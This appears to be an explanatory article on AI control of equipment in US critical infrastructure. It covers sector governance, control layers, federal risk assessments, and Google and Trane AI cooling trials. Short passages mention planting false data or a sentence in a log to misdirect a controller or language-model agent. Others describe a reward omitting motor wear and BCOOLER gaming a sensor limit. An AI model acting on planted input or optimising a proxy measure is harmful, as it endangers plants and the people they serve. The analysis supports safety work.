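# AI agents in US critical infrastructure, and AI that optimises the infrastructure it runs on

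## The sixteen sectors and how their equipment is controlled

In US law, critical infrastructure means the systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Power stations, waterworks, refineries, hospitals and payment networks can all qualify. The federal government sorts them into sixteen sectors and gives each a lead department or agency. Automatic controllers have run pumps, valves and generators in these sectors for decades. More recently, operators in several sectors have let artificial intelligence (AI) adjust equipment without a person approving each action. Some of these systems manage the electricity, cooling or computers that AI needs, so a controller can depend on the service it controls.

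### Where the list comes from

Congress enacted the definition, which predates the list, in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, and it is still law. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how early attempts to turn the definition into an inventory of particular sites went badly. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them.

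President Obama took a different approach in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) of 12 February 2013, which established the sixteen sectors. He put less emphasis on cataloguing assets and more on keeping services running through any kind of hazard. President Biden replaced that directive on 30 April 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22. In 2022 DHS had raised the possibility of new sectors for space and the bioeconomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). A council of thirty departments and agencies then reviewed the whole structure and sent Biden an agreed recommendation in late 2023, but the process produced no new sectors.

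| Lead agency under NSM-22 | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
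| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

Each lead agency is called a sector risk management agency. It works with the sector's owners and operators day to day, assesses the sector's risks, offers technical help and supports incident response. DHS coordinates efforts across sectors through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside the department in 2018 and which NSM-22 makes the national coordinator. CISA also does the work of a sector risk management agency for the eight sectors that DHS leads alone, and it studies how a failure in one sector could spread to others.

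That last task matters for AI because the list has no sector for AI or data centres. Computing fits most naturally under information technology, which DHS leads. A data centre's electricity comes under energy, and any cooling water it takes from a public supply comes under water and wastewater. A controller that trades computing load against power and cooling can therefore concern three lead agencies.

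Congress has defined critical infrastructure in statute, along with the duties of the sector agencies. It expanded those duties in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). The list of sectors, however, is set by a presidential memorandum. A later president can rescind or rewrite the memorandum without Congress, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out three months after Biden signed it.

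President Trump has begun such a revision but not finished it. On 18 March 2025 he issued Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), which gave the national security adviser 180 days to review NSM-22 and other infrastructure policies and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. DHS told GAO that it had paused implementing NSM-22 for this review and that no new sector risk assessments could go ahead until the review ended. In July 2026 DHS gave 31 March 2027 as its estimated date for acting on GAO's recommendation about those assessments. In March 2025 DHS had also ended the legal framework under which companies and officials met in confidence to discuss infrastructure risks.

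None of this has changed the list of sixteen sectors, though much of the work that NSM-22 ordered for them is on hold. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, calls for simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors, with fewer advisory bodies and clearer roles, but it neither lists nor changes the sectors. In *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), Bureaucracy Times, a blog on federal administration, drew attention to a footnote in a GAO report of 28 September 2026, which reported that by August NSM-22 was under review and no longer on the White House's public website. Its removal from the website did not rescind it, and agencies still work within its structure. CISA's strategy of October 2026 includes plans to help sector risk management agencies act locally, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy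 to Bolster National Cyber Defense*.

### What designation does and does not do

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not itself regulate AI. A waterworks does not need a licence or test for an AI controller merely because water is on the list, and designation does not determine whether a person must approve the controller's actions. Biden addressed NSM-22 to federal departments, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Companies and local bodies own most of the infrastructure and are mainly responsible for its security. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the agency's account of NSM-22, lists AI among the changes since 2013 that called for a new directive. This gives officials a reason to pay attention to AI but places no duty on operators.

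Binding duties come from separate laws and regulations. Biden instructed agencies to use their regulatory powers to set minimum security requirements, which the Congressional Research Service read as a move away from the voluntary partnerships that federal policy had favoured since the Clinton years. But an agency needs its own legal authority for each requirement, and many existing rules do not follow sector lines. For example, GAO cites a Securities and Exchange Commission cybersecurity rule that applies to publicly traded companies in any sector.

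Sector membership may soon matter more because of a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, many organisations in the sixteen sectors would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, gave autumn 2026 as the expected date for the final version and warned that many companies could not tell which sector they belonged to, if any. The rule concerns intrusions rather than methods of control, so a break-in at a pumping station would raise the same reporting question whether an AI or a timer ran the pumps.

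### From sensor to safety switch

How much an AI can do to a piece of equipment depends on the AI's position in the control system. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. It comes in layers, which a single pump can illustrate. Suppose the pump fills a town's water tank, which is 10 metres deep and has a floor area of 500 square metres. The town uses 200 cubic metres an hour, the pump can deliver 500, and the utility wants to keep the water 6 metres deep.

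The lowest layer is the sensor. A gauge at the bottom of the tank measures pressure, which rises with the depth of the water, and converts it into an electric current. On a common industrial scale, 4 milliamps means the tank is empty and 20 means it is full, so 6 metres of water in a 10-metre tank gives 13.6. A broken wire gives zero, which distinguishes it from an empty tank.

The local controller comes next. It is typically a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump. Several times a second, it compares the measured level with the setpoint, or target level, and adjusts the pump's speed accordingly. This is closed-loop control, in which measurements lead to new actions without a person relaying them.

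The supervisory system, one level above the local controller, collects readings from this pump and perhaps a hundred others, stores them, raises alarms and sends new setpoints down. If the connection fails, the local controller can keep holding the last setpoint it received. The operator works from the supervisory system's screens, raising the setpoint to 8 metres before a hot day and switching the pump to manual when something looks wrong.

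Safety equipment is separate from all of these. In the example it is a float switch at 9.5 metres that cuts the power to the pump, regardless of the controller's commands. Chemical plants and refineries have a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. The separation matters when a faulty sensor gives both the controller and the operator a wrong reading. If the gauge sticks at 5.8 metres, the controller keeps speeding up the pump to raise the water to a level it has already reached, while the screen shows a nearly normal level and the operator has no reason to step in. With the pump at full speed, the water rises 0.6 metres an hour and reaches the float switch after about six hours. The switch does not depend on the gauge, so it still cuts the power. However, it protects only against overflow, the danger its designers had in mind, and not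 against the tank running dry or the motor wearing out from repeated starts and stops.

An AI that only chooses the setpoint leaves the local controller and the float switch in place, and the controller can reject a setpoint outside a fixed range. If an AI sets the pump's speed directly, fewer safeguards can stop its mistakes before they affect the water. An AI that can rewrite the controller's program can remove the range check.

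### Three ways to choose an action

Control without per-step review, meaning a person's approval of each action before it takes effect, is nothing new at the lower layers. Nobody approves the pump's changes of speed. Most such loops use PID control, which adds up three responses to the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measured level:

speed = K<sub>p</sub>·e + K<sub>i</sub>·∫e dt + K<sub>d</sub>·de/dt

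The proportional term responds to the present error, but on its own it leaves the water below the target level. Suppose K<sub>p</sub> is 50 per cent of full speed per metre, and the pump needs 40 per cent of full speed to match what the town draws. The water then settles 0.8 metres too low, at 5.2 metres. The integral term grows while any error remains, until it supplies the whole 40 per cent and the level returns to 6 metres. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot. An engineer tunes three numbers, one for each term, and the controller does not account for tomorrow's demand or the price of electricity.

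Model predictive control takes the future into account by repeatedly using a model to predict the effects of possible actions and applying the best one. For the tank, the model calculates the level in an hour as the level now plus the change in volume (inflow minus outflow) divided by the floor area. Given forecasts of demand and electricity prices, a solver looks for the cheapest 24-hour pumping schedule that keeps the water between 4 and 8 metres. The controller carries out only the first step, then measures the level and solves the problem again. With the pump off, the water takes ten hours to fall from 8 metres to 4, so the pump can stay off during the expensive part of the day. The limits are explicit, and an engineer can read them. The weakness is that pumps wear and towns grow, so a model that nobody updates slowly becomes less accurate, which is called drift.

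Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward, in simulation, on recorded data or on the real system. Here the reward might be the negative of the electricity bill, minus a large penalty whenever the water level leaves the range from 4 to 8 metres. Over many thousands of trials, training adjusts a neural network so that its actions produce a higher reward. No utility would let an untrained network control a town's water, so most of the trials take place in a simulator, and any errors in the simulator carry over to the finished controller. The reward can also be wrong. If it leaves out wear on the motor, the policy with the lowest electricity bill may start and stop the pump forty times a day.

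A penalty in training is also weaker than a limit, because it discourages a level of 8.5 metres without making it impossible. Engineers therefore put hard checks around a learned controller. They define an operating envelope, the range of states and actions within which the system may work. They also keep a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted one that takes over when the AI leaves the envelope or someone switches it off. For the tank, a PID loop with its setpoint fixed at 6 metres would be a sufficient fallback.

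In practice, engineers combine these methods. A neural network can serve as the model inside model predictive control, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning can pick setpoints for ordinary PID loops. PID control on its own is not AI in any useful sense, and neither is model predictive control with a hand-written model.

### Setpoints and commands

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. The term covers two quite different kinds of machine. One is a learned controller, which takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For the tank, it might produce a setpoint between 4 and 8 metres every five minutes. Its engineers know every output it can give, can clip any that falls outside the range, and can test it on years of simulated weather before it controls a real pump.

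A language-model agent is a model trained largely on text and connected to software tools, and it produces commands or code. If told to cut the pumping bill, it might lower the setpoint, but it might also edit the local controller's program, raise an alarm limit that keeps tripping, or restart a server. Commands can't be limited to a numeric range, so the people who deploy the agent have to use permissions to restrict which accounts it holds, which machines it can reach, and which commands it can run. The agent takes seconds or minutes to make a decision, which is too slow for the fastest control loops. Because it works from text such as logs, manuals and messages, a false or malicious sentence in that text can change what it does.

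The boundary depends on the tools as much as on the model. A language model whose only tool accepts a number between 4 and 8 can affect the equipment only as much as the learned controller can. An agent may also write an ordinary control program that then runs for years without the agent. The risk then depends on that program and how carefully someone checked it.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Systems of the same kind can differ in how much they decide alone. At the lowest degree, the system only gives advice. For example, it recommends 7.2 metres by four o'clock, and the operator decides whether to enter the figure. At the next degree, called per-step review, the system prepares each change but waits for the operator to approve it. Under supervision, or with a human on the loop, the system makes changes itself while a person watches and can intervene. Without supervision, it makes changes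 with nobody watching, and people find out afterwards from an alarm, a log or a customer's complaint.

In practice, people may have less control than these degrees suggest. An operator who receives a request for approval every five minutes gets 288 a day and may well stop reading them. Supervision works only if there is time to intervene. With the tank, there are about six hours between the gauge sticking and the float switch operating, but a fault that develops within a second is too fast for a person to stop. A single product can also work at several degrees at once. It might move the setpoint by up to ten centimetres on its own, ask before any larger change, and only advise on whether to shut the pump down, so a supplier's description of it as "autonomous" is hard to interpret without knowing which actions the word covers.

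A high degree of autonomy does not in itself make a system dangerous. At an unstaffed pumping station at night, a plain PID loop acts without supervision. Utilities accept this because the loop can only change the speed of one pump, and a float switch will stop that pump if the loop makes an error.

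## Where AI is used across the sectors and how much it decides alone

Companies and public bodies use AI in all sixteen sectors, but it acts on physical equipment in fewer than half of the examples below. In the rest it forecasts, inspects, plans, searches documents or sorts cases for staff. The table gives one use for each sector and, where the evidence allows, places it on the scale from advice to unsupervised action. The examples for emergency services, government and healthcare come from the inventories that federal agencies publish of their own AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, analyses these inventories. The other examples rest mainly on operators' and suppliers' accounts of their own systems, so the degree of autonomy is as the company describes it, not as an inspector found it.

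| Sector | Lead agency | One AI use | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | DHS | Learned control of a distillation column (ENEOS Materials, Japan) | Supervised |
| Commercial facilities | DHS | Heating and cooling of an office tower (BrainBox AI, New York) | Supervised |
| Communications | DHS | Retuning antennas to cover for failed mobile sites (T-Mobile) | No per-step review; supervision not stated |
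| Critical manufacturing | DHS | Camera checks for assembly faults (Ford) | Advice |
| Dams | DHS | Forecasts of river flow into reservoirs (Upstream Tech) | Advice |
| Defense industrial base | Defense | Scheduling of submarine construction (Electric Boat) | Not stated |
| Emergency services | DHS | Sorting of threats at FBI field offices | Not stated |
| Energy | Energy | Learned controllers on refinery units | Supervised |
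| Financial services | Treasury | Fraud scoring of card payments (Visa) | Unsupervised |
| Food and agriculture | Agriculture; Health and Human Services | Crop sprayer that detects weeds (John Deere) | Supervised by the driver |
| Government services and facilities | DHS; General Services Administration | Benefits processing (Social Security Administration) | Not stated |
| Healthcare and public health | Health and Human Services | Health and medical services (Department of Veterans Affairs) | Not stated |
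| Information technology | DHS | Data-centre cooling (Google) | Supervised |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | DHS | Search of plant documents (Diablo Canyon, California) | Advice |
| Transportation systems | DHS; Transportation | Driverless taxis (Waymo) | No per-step review; remote staff help on request |
| Water and wastewater systems | Environmental Protection Agency | Detection of defects in sewer video (DC Water) | Advice |

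A single example can't represent a whole sector. A driverless taxi service doesn't show how railways or pipelines use AI, and the chemical example comes from a plant outside the United States.

### Where AI acts on equipment

In seven of the examples, AI changes the state of a machine: process units at chemical plants and refineries, heating and cooling in offices and data centres, mobile antennas, crop sprayers and cars. Most of these machines already had automatic controllers, and the AI took over a higher-level decision, such as choosing a setpoint. Driverless cars are an exception, because the AI replaces a human driver. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sector risk management agencies similarly told DHS in early 2024 that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and that they expected more complex functions to follow.

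Some of these systems act alone because no person could keep up. A crop sprayer moving at 5 metres a second passes a 10-centimetre weed in a fiftieth of a second, so the driver can watch the machine but can't approve each squirt. Driving and card payments also involve decisions too fast for a person to approve one by one. But the temperature of a large building changes over minutes, so an engineer could in principle approve every new cooling setting. Operators give up that review to save energy and staff time, and they could bring it back.

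AI decides little alone in the dam and nuclear examples. It forecasts the inflow to a reservoir while people and conventional controllers work the gates, and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant it finds documents. This is probably in large part because a mistake at a spillway or a reactor may be impossible to undo. Advice can still do harm. If a forecast is far too low and the dam's operator decides to hold back water because of it, the operator is acting on the model's error.

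An AI can decide alone without controlling any physical equipment. In fraud scoring, for example, a model scores a payment and the bank's software accepts or refuses it. One wrong refusal is a nuisance, but a faulty update that refused every payment from one region would be an infrastructure failure. Electricity companies and researchers are also trying language-model agents in grid operation, where the same system may draft a report in one task and propose a switching action in the next.

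Some rows are marked "not stated" because the federal inventories classify AI uses by their importance to a decision, not by how much the system does alone. According to Brookings, the Biden administration required extra detail on systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to uses that are "the principal basis" for an outcome. Between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, agencies removed the high-risk label from 32 uses, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the 32 was the sorting of threats at FBI field offices. Agencies said that in more than half of the 32 cases they removed the label because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

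That reason is hard to apply when software ranks more tips than agents can read. Suppose it ranks a thousand tips and agents have time to read two hundred. A person decides what to do about each of those two hundred, so the AI is not the principal basis for any of those decisions. The other eight hundred go unread because of their rank, so for them the ranking was in effect the decision.

### What inventories and surveys count

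The 2025 federal inventory is the largest public list of AI uses in the US government. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before. Brookings put the rise at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Actual use probably grew by less than either figure, because clearer reporting rules accounted for some of the increase. Of the listed uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or had not reached deployment.

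Agencies also leave out much of the information needed to judge the risk. They labelled 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025. For more than 85 per cent of those already deployed, the inventory lacked some of the required information on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

The inventory is also a poor guide to critical infrastructure because it covers only the government's own AI. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the AI software its staff use, but a waterworks in Ohio doesn't have to list anything. Federal bodies run some infrastructure directly, but the reporting rules leave gaps there too. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, exempts the Department of Defense. The exemption appears to include the Army Corps of Engineers, which operates hundreds of dams. Other agencies only have to certify that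 they use off-the-shelf commercial AI, without describing each use. A learned controller in a commercial building-management package could therefore run a federal office's cooling without its own entry in the inventory.

Surveys cover the private sector, but their questions are broad. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 19.8 per cent of businesses were using AI in the period ending 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7 per cent in information, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent in retail. These industries don't match the sixteen sectors; the bureau's information industry, for instance, includes publishers and film companies as well as telephone networks.

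Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. Since then it has asked about use in any business function. The think tank EIG compared the last survey before the change with the first one after it and found that the gap between the two measures could be large and varied by industry. A chart joining the two series would show a jump caused partly by the new wording. The older question was a better indicator of how much AI controls, but still a weak one, because a consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot would also count.

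*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the same survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Among businesses that used AI, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 per cent, so the results could be skewed if AI users were more or less willing to reply than others. The survey excludes farms, which removes much of the food and agriculture sector. It also samples only businesses, so it would miss a waterworks run by a city department.

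AI control of equipment is probably much rarer than office use of AI, but the records make it look even rarer, and less important, than it is. A survey that counts every business equally gives a refinery with a learned controller on one unit the same weight as a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot. Weighting by employment helps a little, but it still gives little weight to important plants with few staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of firms using AI at 18 per cent, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Engineers may also classify a learned controller as "advanced process control" and answer no to a survey question about AI.

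In early 2024, the sector agencies reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI to DHS, which sorted them into ten categories that GAO reproduced. This list came closest to the subject, but its categories, which include forecasting, event detection, physical security and customer service, do not include the control of equipment. A learned controller on a pump would have to go under "performance optimization", where the example given is supply chains, or "automation of operations", where the example is data entry. The totals for either category would not distinguish it from other uses.

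Suppliers also publish figures, but these tend to overstate use. When a supplier announces how many sites run its AI, it decides which sites count. The total may mix trials with permanent installations, or systems that only recommend actions with systems that take them. It may also include sites where the operator has since switched the AI off. Such a count can show that a product has customers, but measuring how often AI changes a setpoint by itself would require the operators' control logs, which they rarely publish.

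### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and failures

In April 2024, DHS issued safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators. The guidelines divide AI risks into three categories that CISA had drafted in December 2023: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation.

Attackers can use AI against a waterworks that has none. Someone might use a language model to write a convincing message that appears to come from a pump's manufacturer and trick an operator into giving up a password, even if the pump runs on a timer. AI makes such an attack easier or increases its scale, and the remedies are largely ordinary security measures, such as better checks on who is logging in.

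Attacks on AI systems are possible only where those systems are in use. If a learned controller chooses a tank's setpoint from a demand forecast, an intruder could feed it false demand figures that make it draw the tank down. With a language-model agent, the false input might be a sentence planted in a maintenance log. In either case, the attacker doesn't need direct access to the pump, because the AI already has permission to control it.

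Failures in design and implementation don't require an attacker. Examples include the reward that left out motor wear and a demand model that has drifted, and stronger passwords would not help with either. Letting AI control equipment without review of each step raises this risk more directly than the other categories, since a reviewer might have noticed the pump starting and stopping all day.

These categories overlap somewhat. A controller that accepts any demand figure, even an absurd one, has a design flaw whether or not somebody exploits it, and a range check on its inputs would protect against both a broken sensor and an intruder. The division is still useful because different people tend to be responsible for the fixes. A security team can be excellent at keeping intruders out and have no view on whether the reward function was right.

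### The sector assessments and GAO's audit

The categories grew out of risk assessments required by Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the sector risk management agencies to assess within 90 days how AI might endanger their sectors, and to repeat the assessment every year. Nine agencies submitted seventeen assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, which is part of the government sector.

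GAO checked all seventeen assessments against six activities it drew from federal guidance on assessing risk, and none fully covered all six. Fifteen fully documented their method, all seventeen identified uses of AI, and sixteen proposed ways to reduce the risks, including fail-safe systems and kill switches. But only one estimated how likely any harm was, and none fully evaluated the level of risk, which combines likelihood with the size of the harm. Ten did not try to match safeguards to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part.

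An agency can't rank its problems without the missing likelihoods. Suppose a controller at the waterworks could cause an overflow costing $200,000 about once in two years, or a contamination costing $50 million about once in a thousand years. The contamination would do far more harm if it happened, but the overflow has the higher average yearly loss, at $100,000 against $50,000. An agency that knew this might still put contamination first, because some losses are intolerable however rare, but it would know that it was ranking the lower average loss above the higher one.

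The agencies had a fair defence. They told GAO that 90 days was too short and that data on AI's uses and risks in their sectors were scarce, and CISA agreed that there was little history to draw on. Even with little data, assessors can rank risks as more or less likely without making up a precise probability, which might be worse than leaving the likelihood blank. But some of the blanks were due to the DHS template that most of the agencies followed, which did not include likelihood, the level of risk, or safeguards matched to risks.

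GAO checked whether each assessment contained the right elements, not whether the assessors had found the right dangers. An assessment earned full marks for identifying AI uses even if some of those uses were only potential, so the seventeen full marks are weak evidence of what was already in use. GAO also did not publish which agency or sector each finding concerned, because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so an outsider cannot tell from the audit whether the energy assessment was better than the one for dams.

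### What has happened since

DHS had begun fixing the problems before the audit came out. In August 2024 CISA gave the agencies a new template that asked for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, matched safeguards to uses, and allowed for percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template closed most of the gaps but still didn't fully address likelihood. In November DHS published a framework on who is responsible for what when AI is used in critical infrastructure. CISA acknowledged that the framework covered the size of harms but not their likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS close the remaining gaps and share the updated guidance with every sector agency. DHS agreed and promised the guidance by 31 March 2025.

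The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, but President Trump removed the requirement for them on 20 January by revoking the 2023 order. DHS has since delayed the promised guidance by two years, citing the pause on NSM-22. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and its update does not record whether the agencies completed the second round.

In March 2025, DHS also abolished its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, where this work might have continued. The same notice ended confidential meetings between companies and officials, according to the Congressional Research Service. More than a year later, the government replaced the meetings with a set of advisory councils through which companies and agencies can share information on threats (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).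 The councils have an initial term of two years and could take up AI control, but only in an advisory role.

More recent federal action has concentrated on cyber defence. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. It also told the agency to help infrastructure operators get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. These measures could help a waterworks keep out intruders but would do little about an AI controller with a badly chosen reward.

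Some people outside government want to add AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that urged the government to do so, with CISA as the lead agency, to protect models and data centres from cyberthreats that could spread. Designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools, but it would not by itself establish how many pumps, furnaces or cooling plants AI already adjusts in the sixteen existing sectors.

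## AI control of data-centre cooling, from Google in 2016 to AI clusters in 2026

Data-centre cooling is one of the best-documented cases of AI adjusting equipment that computing depends on. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and they slow down or switch off if it builds up. In a large data centre, water usually carries the heat away. Chillers, large refrigeration machines, cool the water that circulates to the server halls and pass the heat to a second loop of water. Cooling towers outside release the heat to the air, mostly by evaporation. When the weather is cold enough, the towers can provide the cooling while the chillers' compressors stay off.

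Each machine has its own setpoints, and changing one machine's setpoints affects the others. If the tower fans run faster, they use more electricity but return colder water, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the temperature, the humidity, the heat load and the number of machines running. Conventional plants follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, which can't cover every combination of conditions. An AI controller saves energy where it finds better settings than the rules do.

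### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. The staff vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, a simple form of per-step review. Google reported a 40 per cent cut in the energy used for cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that other researchers criticised that figure in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

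By 2018, Google was letting the AI adjust the cooling itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traced the idea to the data-centre operators. They had learned some new practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment rather than less. But implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without implementing them manually.

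The operators' complaints about their workload don't show that their review was unnecessary. A record of how often they rejected recommendations, and why, would have been better evidence, but Gamble and Gao didn't provide one.

### The five-minute cycle and its safeguards

The controller runs in the cloud. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors and feeds it to deep neural networks, which predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures. There are billions of possible combinations. The controller eliminates those in which it has low confidence, then picks the remaining one that meets a list of safety constraints and has the lowest predicted energy use.

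This design checks each instruction twice. The controller checks its choice against a list of constraints the operators wrote before sending anything, and the local control system at the data centre checks the instructions against its own constraints before passing them to the equipment. A programming error in the cloud software can't switch off the local check. But a faulty sensor might defeat both checks unless the local system has other measurements to compare, just as the stuck gauge in the water tank misled both controller and operator.

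Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms:

1. continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety constraints
2. automatic failover to a neutral state if a breach occurs
3. smooth transfer during a failover, so that the plant doesn't change suddenly
4. the two checks on every action
5. constant communication between the cloud controller and the plant
6. estimates of uncertainty, so that only high-confidence actions go ahead
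7. conventional rules as a backup
8. a human override that takes precedence over the AI at any time

The uncertainty estimates and the two checks can stop a bad action before it is taken. Most of the other safeguards limit the damage afterwards, and they rely on the backup rules being good enough to run the plant. To make it easier for the rules to take over, Google confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used. This saved less energy but kept the plant fairly close to conditions the rules could manage. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

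The cloud-based controller itself runs in a data centre that needs cooling, so a cooling failure there could take the controller down too. The backup rules run on site, so a data centre that loses its connection to the cloud can go back to conventional automation.

### What the 30 per cent measured

Google reported that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12 per cent at launch and by around 30 per cent nine months later. It measured efficiency as the electricity needed per ton of cooling, a ton being about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal. A plant that used 0.60 kilowatts per ton would use 0.53 after a 12 per cent improvement and 0.42 after a 30 per cent improvement. These savings apply only to cooling, so in a data centre where cooling takes a tenth of the electricity, a 30 per cent saving would reduce total electricity use by 3 per cent.

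The comparison was with the plants' own performance before AI control, so any later repairs, milder weather or changes in the servers' heat load could count in the AI's favour. Gamble and Gao attributed the rise from 12 to 30 per cent to learning, because the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to over 80 million in the same period. That is plausible, but their chart shows a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had run for less than a year. The early points must either cover only a few months of AI control or include months before it began. Either way, the figure could change without any learning. The season clearly mattered, since one operator praised the AI for exploiting winter conditions to make colder water than usual.

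### The trials with Trane

DeepMind and Google got firmer evidence by working with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, to test a similar controller in commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) described live trials at two sites. One was a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

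Their controller, BCOOLER, works from 50 sensor readings. Every five minutes it selects water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps and towers to run. Ten neural networks, identical except for their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data, each predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor will reach. The more the ten disagree, the less certain the prediction. For an upper limit *u*, BCOOLER keeps a candidate action only if

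μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation among them. Take a limit of 45°F (7.2°C) on the chilled water. An average prediction of 44.5°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.8. BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 candidates in this way and usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with an allowance for uncertainty. About one time in twenty it tries an action that looks promising but uncertain, in order to learn from the result.

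It needs these experiments because the old rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data showed little about the effect of changing them. Early versions of the networks predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, regardless of the proposed action, and the team wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge to detect this. The team also trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own periods of control, though it had about ten times as much from the old rules. It kept a hand-written rule for one decision, how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

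The trial design dealt with the main weakness of Google's before-and-after figure. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both operated under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The team discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. In three-month trials, BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the conventional controller at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use site, and kept within the sensor limits about as often.

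Trane had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger in an average building. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines had little spare capacity and it had fewer ways to adjust them. All the authors worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane. Even so, a saving of 9 or 13 per cent compared with a controller running in the same months is stronger evidence that AI caused the saving than a 30 per cent saving compared with an earlier period.

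The conventional controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building system accepted them only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action, sometimes because the constraints contradicted each other. Either side could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. The building system ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before it reached the equipment.

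One of BCOOLER's successes shows the limits of such checks. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues counted this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. But if the main pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the water was actually at 47°F and exceeded the limit. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor would also have made the learned correction wrong until BCOOLER adapted.

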